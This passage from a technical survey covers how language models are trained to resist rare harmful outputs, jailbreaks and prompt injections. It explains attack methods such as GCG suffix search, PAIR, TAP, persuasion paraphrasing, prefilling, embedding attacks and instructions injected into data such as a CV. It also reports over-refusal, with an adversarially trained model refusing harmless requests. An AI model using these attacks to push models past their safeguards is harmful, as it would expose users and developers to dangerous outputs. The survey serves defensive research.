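Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with high $p_i$, which a small test set may not contain. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log p$ for the riskiest queries falls as a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. This tenfold increase in queries cuts $-\log p$ by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another quarter. It should therefore reach 3.9 at 100,000 queries, which is a failure probability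 of about 2% for the riskiest query.

The forecasting method was tested on Claude models with queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for spotting a danger early but imprecise for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes less computation to estimate than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption.

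### How worst-of-n weights the samples

Developers can also train on the worst of $n$ samples. For a given prompt, let $u$ be an answer's loss quantile, the share of the model's answers that have a lower loss. The answer is the worst of $n$ if the other $n-1$ all have lower losses, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the worst, so the weight at quantile $u$ is

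$$n\,u^{n-1}$$

For $n = 4$, the worst possible answer gets a weight of 4, the median answer 0.5 and the mildest 0. An average gives every answer a weight of 1. CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$, gives a weight of $1/\alpha$ to every answer in that fraction and 0 to the rest.

| Objective | Weight at u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 | u = 1 | Share of weight on the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
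| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Worst of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 4 | 68% |
| Worst of 16 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 16 | 99% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Worst-of-4 and CVaR over the worst quarter have the same maximum weight, but worst-of-4 has no cutoff, so the model still learns a little from ordinary answers.

*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that both are cases of one method, which sorts the sampled rewards and gives each rank a weight. With a batch of eight answers, a simple worst-of-4 method would split them into two groups and learn from the worst answer in each. *OrderGrad* instead averages over all 70 ways to choose four of the eight. The worst answer in the batch is the worst in 35 of these groups, and the next four are the worst in 20, 10, 4 and 1, so five answers contribute instead of two. The extra computation takes about a millisecond even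 for batches of 10,000.

A larger $n$ still makes the gradient noisier. The average squared weight is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$, so if answers at every quantile are equally noisy, estimating the worst-of-100 gradient takes about 50 times as many samples as estimating the gradient of the average to the same precision. In a small test with a known answer, Parmas and colleagues also found that drawing larger sets brought their estimate closer to the true CVaR gradient but increased its variance.

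With pass-or-fail rewards, worst-of-n only changes how much each prompt counts. If a prompt's failure rate is $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples fails is $1-(1-p)^n$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $n(1-p)^{n-1}$. For $n = 8$, a prompt with a 1% failure rate therefore counts about 7.5 times as much as it would in the average, while a prompt with a 50% failure rate counts only 0.06 times as much. At a 50% failure rate, nearly every group of eight contains a failure, so a small improvement hardly changes the worst result. Worst-of-n therefore suits models that already fail rarely, and it can give little weight to the prompts where a model fails most.

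### When none of the samples fails

The samples become less informative as the model improves. If 1% of answers fail, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure ($0.99^8$). If 0.1% fail, the share rises to 99.2%. The rewards in these groups give GRPO no training signal. When one of the eight answers fails, it gets a score of about −2.6, so the training signal consists of rare, large corrections.

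*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, any remaining gradient comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 math problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

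Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues observed the same problem in a model small enough that they could compute the exact probability of a bad output (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025). They trained DistilGPT2 to complete one prompt with at most two tokens and counted completions containing words from a list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made these completions rarer, but then made little further progress because it hardly ever sampled them.

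### When the judge is wrong

The judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of harmless answers. Only one in six flagged answers is a real failure. If training cuts the failure rate to 0.01%, only about one in fifty is real, and most of the training signal pushes the model away from harmless answers.

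Judges can be less accurate than this. On the same answers from Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 answers from one of the Qwen models, 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's were correct. When both judges flagged an answer, they were right 88% of the time. A similar problem arises at the end of training. *GPT-Red* reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a set of human-written prompt injections, the only injection that appeared to succeed had been graded incorrectly.

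Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the answer that a reward model scores highest, has the opposite bias, favouring answers that the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-$n$ is still optimal for winning pairwise comparisons if it is properly tuned and the models meet minimal quality conditions. Nobody has shown the same for training on the worst of $n$.

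### Getting more signal from rare failures

One remedy is to choose prompts where failures are more common. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure for this, the fraction of prompts whose sampled answers have different rewards. Dynamic sampling draws extra prompts and discards those whose answers all get the same reward. At a 1% failure rate, it needs about 13 groups of eight answers to find one group with differing rewards, and at 0.1% it needs about 125. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that this still spends compute on the answers it discards. Its method instead predicts each prompt's success rate before sampling and keeps prompts in the middle range. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a related method that reweights whole tasks, because the share of uninformative groups varies greatly between them. This substantially improved results on the worst task.

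Researchers developed most of these methods for reasoning tasks, where a problem that the model solves half the time is good for training. In safety training, a filter that keeps only prompts with middling success rates would discard a prompt with a 0.1% failure rate, even though that failure may matter a lot.

Importance sampling can produce failures that ordinary sampling misses. Zhao and colleagues train a second model to imitate a distorted version of the first. The distortion multiplies the probability of each answer with reward $r$ by $e^{-\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the first model gives a good answer with reward 1 99.9% of the time and a bad one with reward −5 0.1% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the bad answer makes up 29% of the distorted distribution. Training then lowers the first model's probability of giving the bad answers that the second model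 finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the average reward high.

In the two-token test, this method made bad completions much rarer than ordinary training did, with almost the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. For a given average performance, their method produced fewer bad answers, especially where bad answers were already rare. It needs two sets of samples per step, so they gave it half as many updates to make the comparison fair. The advantage depended on training nearly to convergence, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better when training was far from finished. If the starting model rarely fails, the second model has little to learn from, which may limit the method on the strongest models. The second model would also be dangerous if misused, since it is trained to produce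 harmful answers.

Graded rewards can distinguish between answers that all pass. For its jailbreak training, *GPT-Red* used rubrics that score how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one, so a partly harmful answer gets a worse score than a clean refusal. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows how a second reward term keeps the variance above zero when every pass-or-fail reward is the same. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between rewards. If seven refusals have a harm score of 0.00 and an eighth has 0.01, the eighth gets the same advantage of −2.6 as a serious failure would. Graded rewards then train the model on tiny, possibly meaningless differences in the judge's scores.

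Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes the objective instead of the samples. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with CVaR, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also builds on this objective. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simple version that trains on the worst 5% of samples discards the other 95%. Risk-sensitive training also can't learn from a failure that never appears in the samples. Parmas and colleagues tested a related objective on mathematics, rewarding correct answers while penalising length through selected ranks. This made answers much shorter without substantially reducing the share of problems solved, whereas adding the two rewards together worked poorly. The result is encouraging for rank weights, but it may not carry over to dangerous answers, which are far rarer than overly long ones.

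### Training for the way a model will be sampled

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) take the number of attempts into account from the start. They compare the worst of $N$ answers from the trained model with the worst of $N$ answers from its starting model, and prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best model for this comparison if it uses a suitably transformed reward.

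The practical method first samples 100 answers per prompt from the starting model. It then replaces each new answer's reward with its rank among those 100, a number $u$ that runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the opposite direction from the loss quantile. Finally, it transforms the rank, for example to $-e^{-10u}$, and trains on the result. With this transformation, moving from the worst answer to the tenth percentile raises the reward by 0.63, while moving from the median to the best raises it by only 0.007. In a simulation, it came close to the best transformation for $N = 4$.

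Balashankar and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on human judgements of harmlessness. Their method won up to 5% more worst-of-n comparisons than the best competing method. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The win rate measures which method's worst answer is better, not how often those worst answers are dangerous. The ranking step is also limited, because 100 samples usually won't include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Every answer worse than all 100 then gets the same rank of 0, whether it is slightly rude or seriously harmful.

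## How are language models trained to resist jailbreaks and prompt injections?

Rare failures take a long time to turn up in sampled answers, so in adversarial training, developers search for them. This search takes little compute for images because pixels can be changed slightly, but text doesn't allow such slight changes. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to make a harmful answer more likely. But a small change in that direction almost always produces numbers that don't match any token's embedding, so nobody could type the result.

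Attackers therefore use the gradient only to narrow down which tokens to try. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights. It adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the suffix's tokens, tests them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such search takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, even for a model with 7 billion parameters. A training run of 500 steps with eight new prompts each would need 4,000 searches, or about 1,300 GPU-hours. Developers have avoided this much computation by shortening the search, searching over embeddings instead of words, or leaving the search out.

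Other attacks don't use gradients. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's responses. PAP rephrases the request using persuasion techniques, and AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the target's reply.

### A pool of searched prompts

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests for testing attacks and defences. With it, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a training method called R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which keeps its prompts from one step to the next so that no search starts from scratch. The pool holds 180 prompts, each paired with the opening words of a harmful answer. Training then repeats four steps:

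1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model on the improved prompts.
4. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts.

The loss has three terms:

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{utility}}$$

Here $x$ is the attacked prompt, $t$ the harmful opening and $r$ a fixed refusal. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful opening, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The first term is 2.3 when the harmful opening has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.01, so it has little effect once the attack has failed.

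Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B against a single attack, GCG, for 500 steps, which took 128 GPU-hours. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of test cases. They compare this with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which is a different model. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because it has the same base model and no adversarial training. The R2D2 model did better than Zephyr against every attack, but the gain was smaller against PAIR, TAP and other attacks that don't resemble GCG. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues found that the R2D2 model also refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story".

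### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of length about $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear steps. Its prompt consists of $N$ worked examples of an unknown linear rule, each with an input and an answer, followed by a new input whose answer it must predict. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and later faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its squared error under attack is at most

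$$O(d)+O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of features in each input. The last term stays the same if the attack becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long.

The proof assumes that the parameters start from a particular initialisation and that the suffixes are not much longer than the prompt. It also replaces the true worst-case loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Even with these simplifications, setting $M_{\text{train}}$ equal to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$ makes the last term of order $N^2$, which may be large. The theorem therefore shows how fast the training suffix must grow to keep the guarantee from getting worse, but not that the error is small. It also doesn't show whether 20 tokens is enough for a real language model, since its constants are for a regression problem.

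Fu and colleagues tested the idea by training five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacking them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Under GCG attacks, the attack success rate per case correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at above 0.7 on every model. This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish the square root in particular, because any ratio that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably correlate too. For four suffix attacks not used in training, the correlation was strong on some models and absent on others, partly because two of those attacks rarely worked after training.

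Training on 20-token adversarial suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. It took about 13 hours per model, compared with nearly 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The training also gave some protection against attacks that use no suffix. On Vicuna-7B, 20-token training reduced the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, from 84% to 42%, while 50-token training reduced it only to 55%.

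### Searching over embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses attacks that don't have to be text. It adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, so the attack can follow the gradient directly, as attacks on images do. Running ten steps of this attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five steps of GCG.

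Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of request $x$, $\hat{y}$ for a harmful answer and $y$ for a safe one. The inner problem finds the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

The outer step then lowers

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+L_{\text{utility}}$$

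The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. The term could dominate training long after the harmful answer's probability had become negligible, so Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs. They also tried R2D2's version of this term, which levels off by itself, but it gave a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness.

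A second version, CAPO, uses a loss similar to DPO's, with the safe answer as the preferred one. This loss already penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, so CAPO can preserve the model's usefulness without training on harmless conversations.

CAT and CAPO were tested on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 HarmBench requests and three attacks that were not part of the training (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). CAT reduced average attack success on all four of its models, although PAIR still often worked against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. With CAPO, Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack on every request, but 40 requests are too few to establish a failure rate of zero. A model that fails on 5% of requests would pass all 40 about one time in eight. In a control, the same fine-tuning without the embedding attacks did not improve robustness, so the gains came from training on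 those attacks.

### Why embedding attacks help against text

It is not obvious why a model should learn anything about real prompts from inputs that nobody can type. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account. They use the one-layer linear transformer again, but add an embedding matrix that transforms each input before the model processes it. Training attacks move the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, while test attacks move the last $M$ of the $N$ original inputs by up to $\rho$. The error under a test attack is then at most

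$$O\bigg(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\bigg)+O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so training on embedding attacks also protects against input attacks. Intuitively, an input change of size $\rho$ moves an embedding by at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value, so training that covers all embedding changes up to that size also covers the ones that real inputs can produce.

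This intuition transfers only partly to language models. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length in their experiments. If two unrelated words have embeddings of similar length at right angles, the distance between them is about 140% of that length. Swapping a single word would therefore take an attacker far outside the region that training covered, and a suffix adds tokens that were not in the original prompt. The theorem makes it plausible that robustness carries over, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

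The theory also overlooks the error of a model that always predicts zero. As $\epsilon$ grows with the embedding matrix held fixed, the model's predictions shrink towards zero. Attacks can't change the predictions of a model that always predicts zero, and the $O(1)$ term absorbs its constant error. A language model that refuses every request is similarly robust.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are similar. With $\epsilon = 1$ and singular values of 1 and 2, the ratio of $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ to $\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4$ is 8.5. With both values at 1.5, it is 1.7. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values and call the result ER-CAT. They compared it with CAT on six models under six attacks. Neither method uses any of these attacks in training. The table gives, as percentages, the ASR per attempt, averaged over five attempts per prompt, and the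 win rate against an older OpenAI model, which measures answer quality.

| Model and measure | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 64.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, answer quality | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 24.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, answer quality | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |

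On Vicuna, ER-CAT preserved much more answer quality than CAT but was somewhat less robust, and on Llama-2 the trade-off was reversed. On Llama-3.1-8B, quality fell from 45.7% with CAT to 29.7% with ER-CAT, with little change in robustness. It isn't clear that the penalty caused the gains. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could preserve quality by itself. Making the penalty five times stronger also changed the results surprisingly little.

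### Changing the model's inner activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the attack deeper in the network by altering the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They suspect that ordinary safety training only suppresses harmful abilities, and that attacks on the activations reach those abilities more directly because later layers represent meaning more abstractly than embeddings do.

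If $f$ stands for the layers before the attack and $g$ for the layers after it, the inner problem is to find a small change that produces the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

The outer step trains the model to give the safe answer $y$ despite this change, by lowering $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y)$. Sheshadri and colleagues attack four evenly spaced layers at once, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. To keep the model useful, they penalise changes in its predictions on harmless conversations.

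They combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The training included none of the test attacks in the table, which shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (gradient-guided) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
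| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which became more successful. The Llama-3 comparison has no model trained only with embedding attacks, so it can't show how much the latent attacks added. The absolute attack success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most answers their automatic judge counted as harmful were harmless.

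Latent attacks can help remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily find it by searching prompts, so Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors by eliciting the bad behaviour from the model's activations instead. The method later proved hard to reproduce as a jailbreak defence, and a retrained Llama-3 version was clearly weaker than the released one.

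### Mixing paraphrases with embedding attacks

That attempt at reproduction comes from Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, who found that models trained only on continuous attacks remain vulnerable to reworded requests. Their remedy is to start the continuous search from a reworded request. The set of attacks on a request $x$ becomes

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

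where $R(x)$ contains PAP paraphrases of $x$, drawn from 40 persuasion strategies. In about half of the training batches the embedding attack starts from a paraphrase, and in the rest it starts from the plain request. The loss has the same three parts as before. Paraphrases are cheap to generate, so training Zephyr-7B takes about two hours on one GPU.

Dékány and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one of the attacks works. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, this rate is 30%. The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B on 40 requests, in percent. (The R2D2 model shares Zephyr's base model, as before.)

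| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| At least one attack | 100.0 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 15.0 |

PAP is the only text attack in MixAT's default training. PAIR and TAP also reword requests, so they test generalisation only mildly. GCG is a harder test, and MixAT remains weakest against it. MixAT lowered the at-least-one rate from 90% to 25% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. The latent method's rate on Llama-3-8B was 40% with the released model and 67.5% with the retrained one.

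Neither paraphrases nor embedding attacks are enough alone. Training on paraphrases without embedding attacks left Zephyr with an at-least-one rate of 77.5%. Using both in separate batches lowered it to 22.5%, only three requests worse than combining them. Rerunning the search during training matters more. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated every attack in advance against the original model, the at-least-one rate doubled on Zephyr and rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. This is direct evidence that adversarial training needs attacks that are updated as the model changes. Adding a small share of GCG prompts reduced the rate on Zephyr to 7.5% but made training several times slower.

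### Testing under realistic settings

Dékány and colleagues also checked how much such results depend on test conditions, including the use of the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's words from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed that researchers turned the template on to test safety and off to test usefulness, which no deployed assistant can do. When Dékány and colleagues kept it on for both, R2D2's score on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, dropped from 56.1% to 47.8%, while MixAT's barely changed.

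Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, had a larger effect on robustness. Dékány and colleagues normally used 4 bits for both training and testing. Without quantisation, the at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT. The usual figures may therefore overstate the robustness of a model run at full precision.

They then varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt. The average success rate hardly changed, but at higher temperatures more prompts produced at least one harmful answer among the ten.

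The measurements are also noisy. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. When Dékány and colleagues replaced the 40 requests with 240 and left out the most compute-intensive attacks, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against MixAT rose from 0% to 6.7%. MixAT's lead over earlier methods is much too large to be noise, but a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

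### Rerouting harmful representations

Circuit breakers avoid the inner search for attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model must pass through similar internal states whenever it writes one. They therefore use harmful answers rather than attacks as training data, and train the model to disrupt the activations that accompany those answers.

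The method uses two datasets, one of harmful text and one of ordinary conversations, together with a frozen copy of the original model. Write $h_0(x)$ for the frozen model's activations on text $x$ and $h(x)$ for those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x),h(x))\big),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\|h_0(x)-h(x)\|$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, so the model can't continue coherently. It keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. At first, all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and by the end both losses count equally. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, Zou and colleagues remove the request and keep only the harmful answer, because the request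 would put the model in a refusing state, leaving nothing to reroute.

Zou and colleagues tested ten conditions, from plain requests to attacks on the model's activations. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral, the success rate of prefilling, which writes the start of the model's reply to skip the refusal, fell from 95.0% to 4.9%, while PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time. None of the attacks was in the training data, but the researchers chose the method's settings using ready-made attacks from HarmBench, so the attacks were not entirely unseen.

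In the same tests, R2D2's average was 31.7%, and PAIR succeeded in 59.9% of cases. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 40% for PAIR against R2D2, and Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5%. Given such large differences, a defence's success rate reflects the attacker's set-up as much as the defence. The same problem soon appeared with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success of embedding attacks from under 16% to 100% on both models, though only an attacker with the model's weights can use them.

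### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection calls for different training. The injected instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model has to learn whose instructions to follow. For example, "Print 10" is a reasonable request from a user but an attack when it appears in a job applicant's CV.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to a flaw in old telephone networks, where a caller could whistle a control tone into the handset and make free calls. Engineers fixed that by moving control signals to a separate channel. In StruQ, an application submits its instruction and its data separately. A front end places reserved tokens between the two and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary.

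The model then has to learn to ignore instructions that appear in the data. Chen and colleagues take ordinary instruction-following examples and insert a second instruction into the data of some of them. The target answer still responds only to the real instruction, and the loss is the usual $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The injections come from templates written in advance, so training involves no inner search for the worst attack. On Llama and Mistral models, every hand-written attack then succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Llama, the success rate of TAP fell from 97% to 9% and that of GCG from 97% to 58%, though neither attack was used in training. OpenAI later trained GPT-4o mini with a more general version of this idea, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools.

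A successor called SecAlign also trains the model on what not to say. For a prompt with an injection, the preferred answer $y_w$ responds to the user and the rejected answer $y_l$ responds to the attacker. Training applies the DPO loss to this pair. SecAlign's developers reported that the model stayed almost as useful, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the method made bigger models much less useful on agent tasks.

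They traced part of the loss to a shortcut the model had learned, which was to ignore whatever instruction came last, because SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data. In many agent tasks the last instruction is the user's request, so the model returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the start. SecAlign also took its training answers from an old dataset written by another model, which trained the new model to imitate that model's style as well as to resist injections. Meta-SecAlign instead has the undefended model write both answers itself, one to the user's task without the injection and one to the injected task alone.

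The table shows how each change affected Llama-3.3-70B, with all figures in percentages. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as file readers, WASP tests web navigation, and InjecAgent is another test of agents under prompt injection. Benign utility is the share of tasks the model completes when it is not under attack.

| Measure | Undefended | Injection at end, own answers | Varied position, own answers | Varied position, older model's answers | Varied position, GPT-5's answers |
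|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, benign utility | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 57.7 |
| WASP, benign utility | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 28.5 |

The two versions with an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo complete only 15.5% of the tasks. An agent that returns nothing can't forward private data, so a low attack success rate is meaningless without the task completion rate. Training on GPT-5's answers gave much weaker protection than training on Llama's own, even though GPT-5's are better written. This supports the view that unfamiliar answers divert training towards style.

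The training data included none of these agent tasks. It consisted of everyday instructions with simple injections, such as a question about yoga inside a request for a recipe. Chen and colleagues report that the model also resists GCG better than SecAlign, although its training included no optimised attacks. They describe the work as an initial step towards secure agents, not a solution to prompt injection.

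## What happens when attacker and defender learn together?

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as the model trained on it improves. For example, MixAT, a method from Dékány and colleagues, protected models much less well when all the attacks were generated at the start of training. Developers have usually dealt with this by training in rounds, in which they train an attacking model against the current defender, then train the defender on the attacks it finds. Only one side learns at a time, so the attacker learns attacks against a model that is about to change, and the defender soon runs out of new attacks to learn from.

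In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time, each against a current or recent version of the other. The attacker does the inner search for attacks. GCG starts a new search for every prompt, whereas a trained attacker can use what worked before to write an attack in seconds. However, the attacker's skill then limits the search, and the two models can cycle through the same strategies without making progress.

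### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each game starts from a plain request, either harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, or harmless, such as one about reading public files. The model first acts as attacker, rewriting the request to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious, and then as defender, answering the rewritten request. In both roles it reasons privately first, and the opponent sees only the final text. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

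The defender gains a fixed reward if its answer is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the same with the signs reversed. If both rewards are 1, the defender's totals are:

| | Defender refuses | Defender answers safely | Defender answers harmfully |
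|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Harmless prompts discourage the defender from refusing everything. When they make up half of the prompts, a defender that always refuses averages a reward of 1, while a perfect defender averages 2. The attacker earns an extra reward for preserving the intent of the original request, so that the defender keeps receiving both harmless and harmful prompts.

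Because one set of parameters learns from opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role, a step they found critical. Suppose the defender scores 2, 2, 2 and 0 in four games, so the attacker scores −2, −2, −2 and 0. The best attack and the worst defence both score 0, which is also the mean of all eight scores, so normalising the scores together would neither reinforce the attack nor discourage the defence. Subtracting each role's own mean and dividing by its standard deviation instead gives the best attack about +1.7 and the worst defence about −1.7.

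### Self-play against fixed opponents

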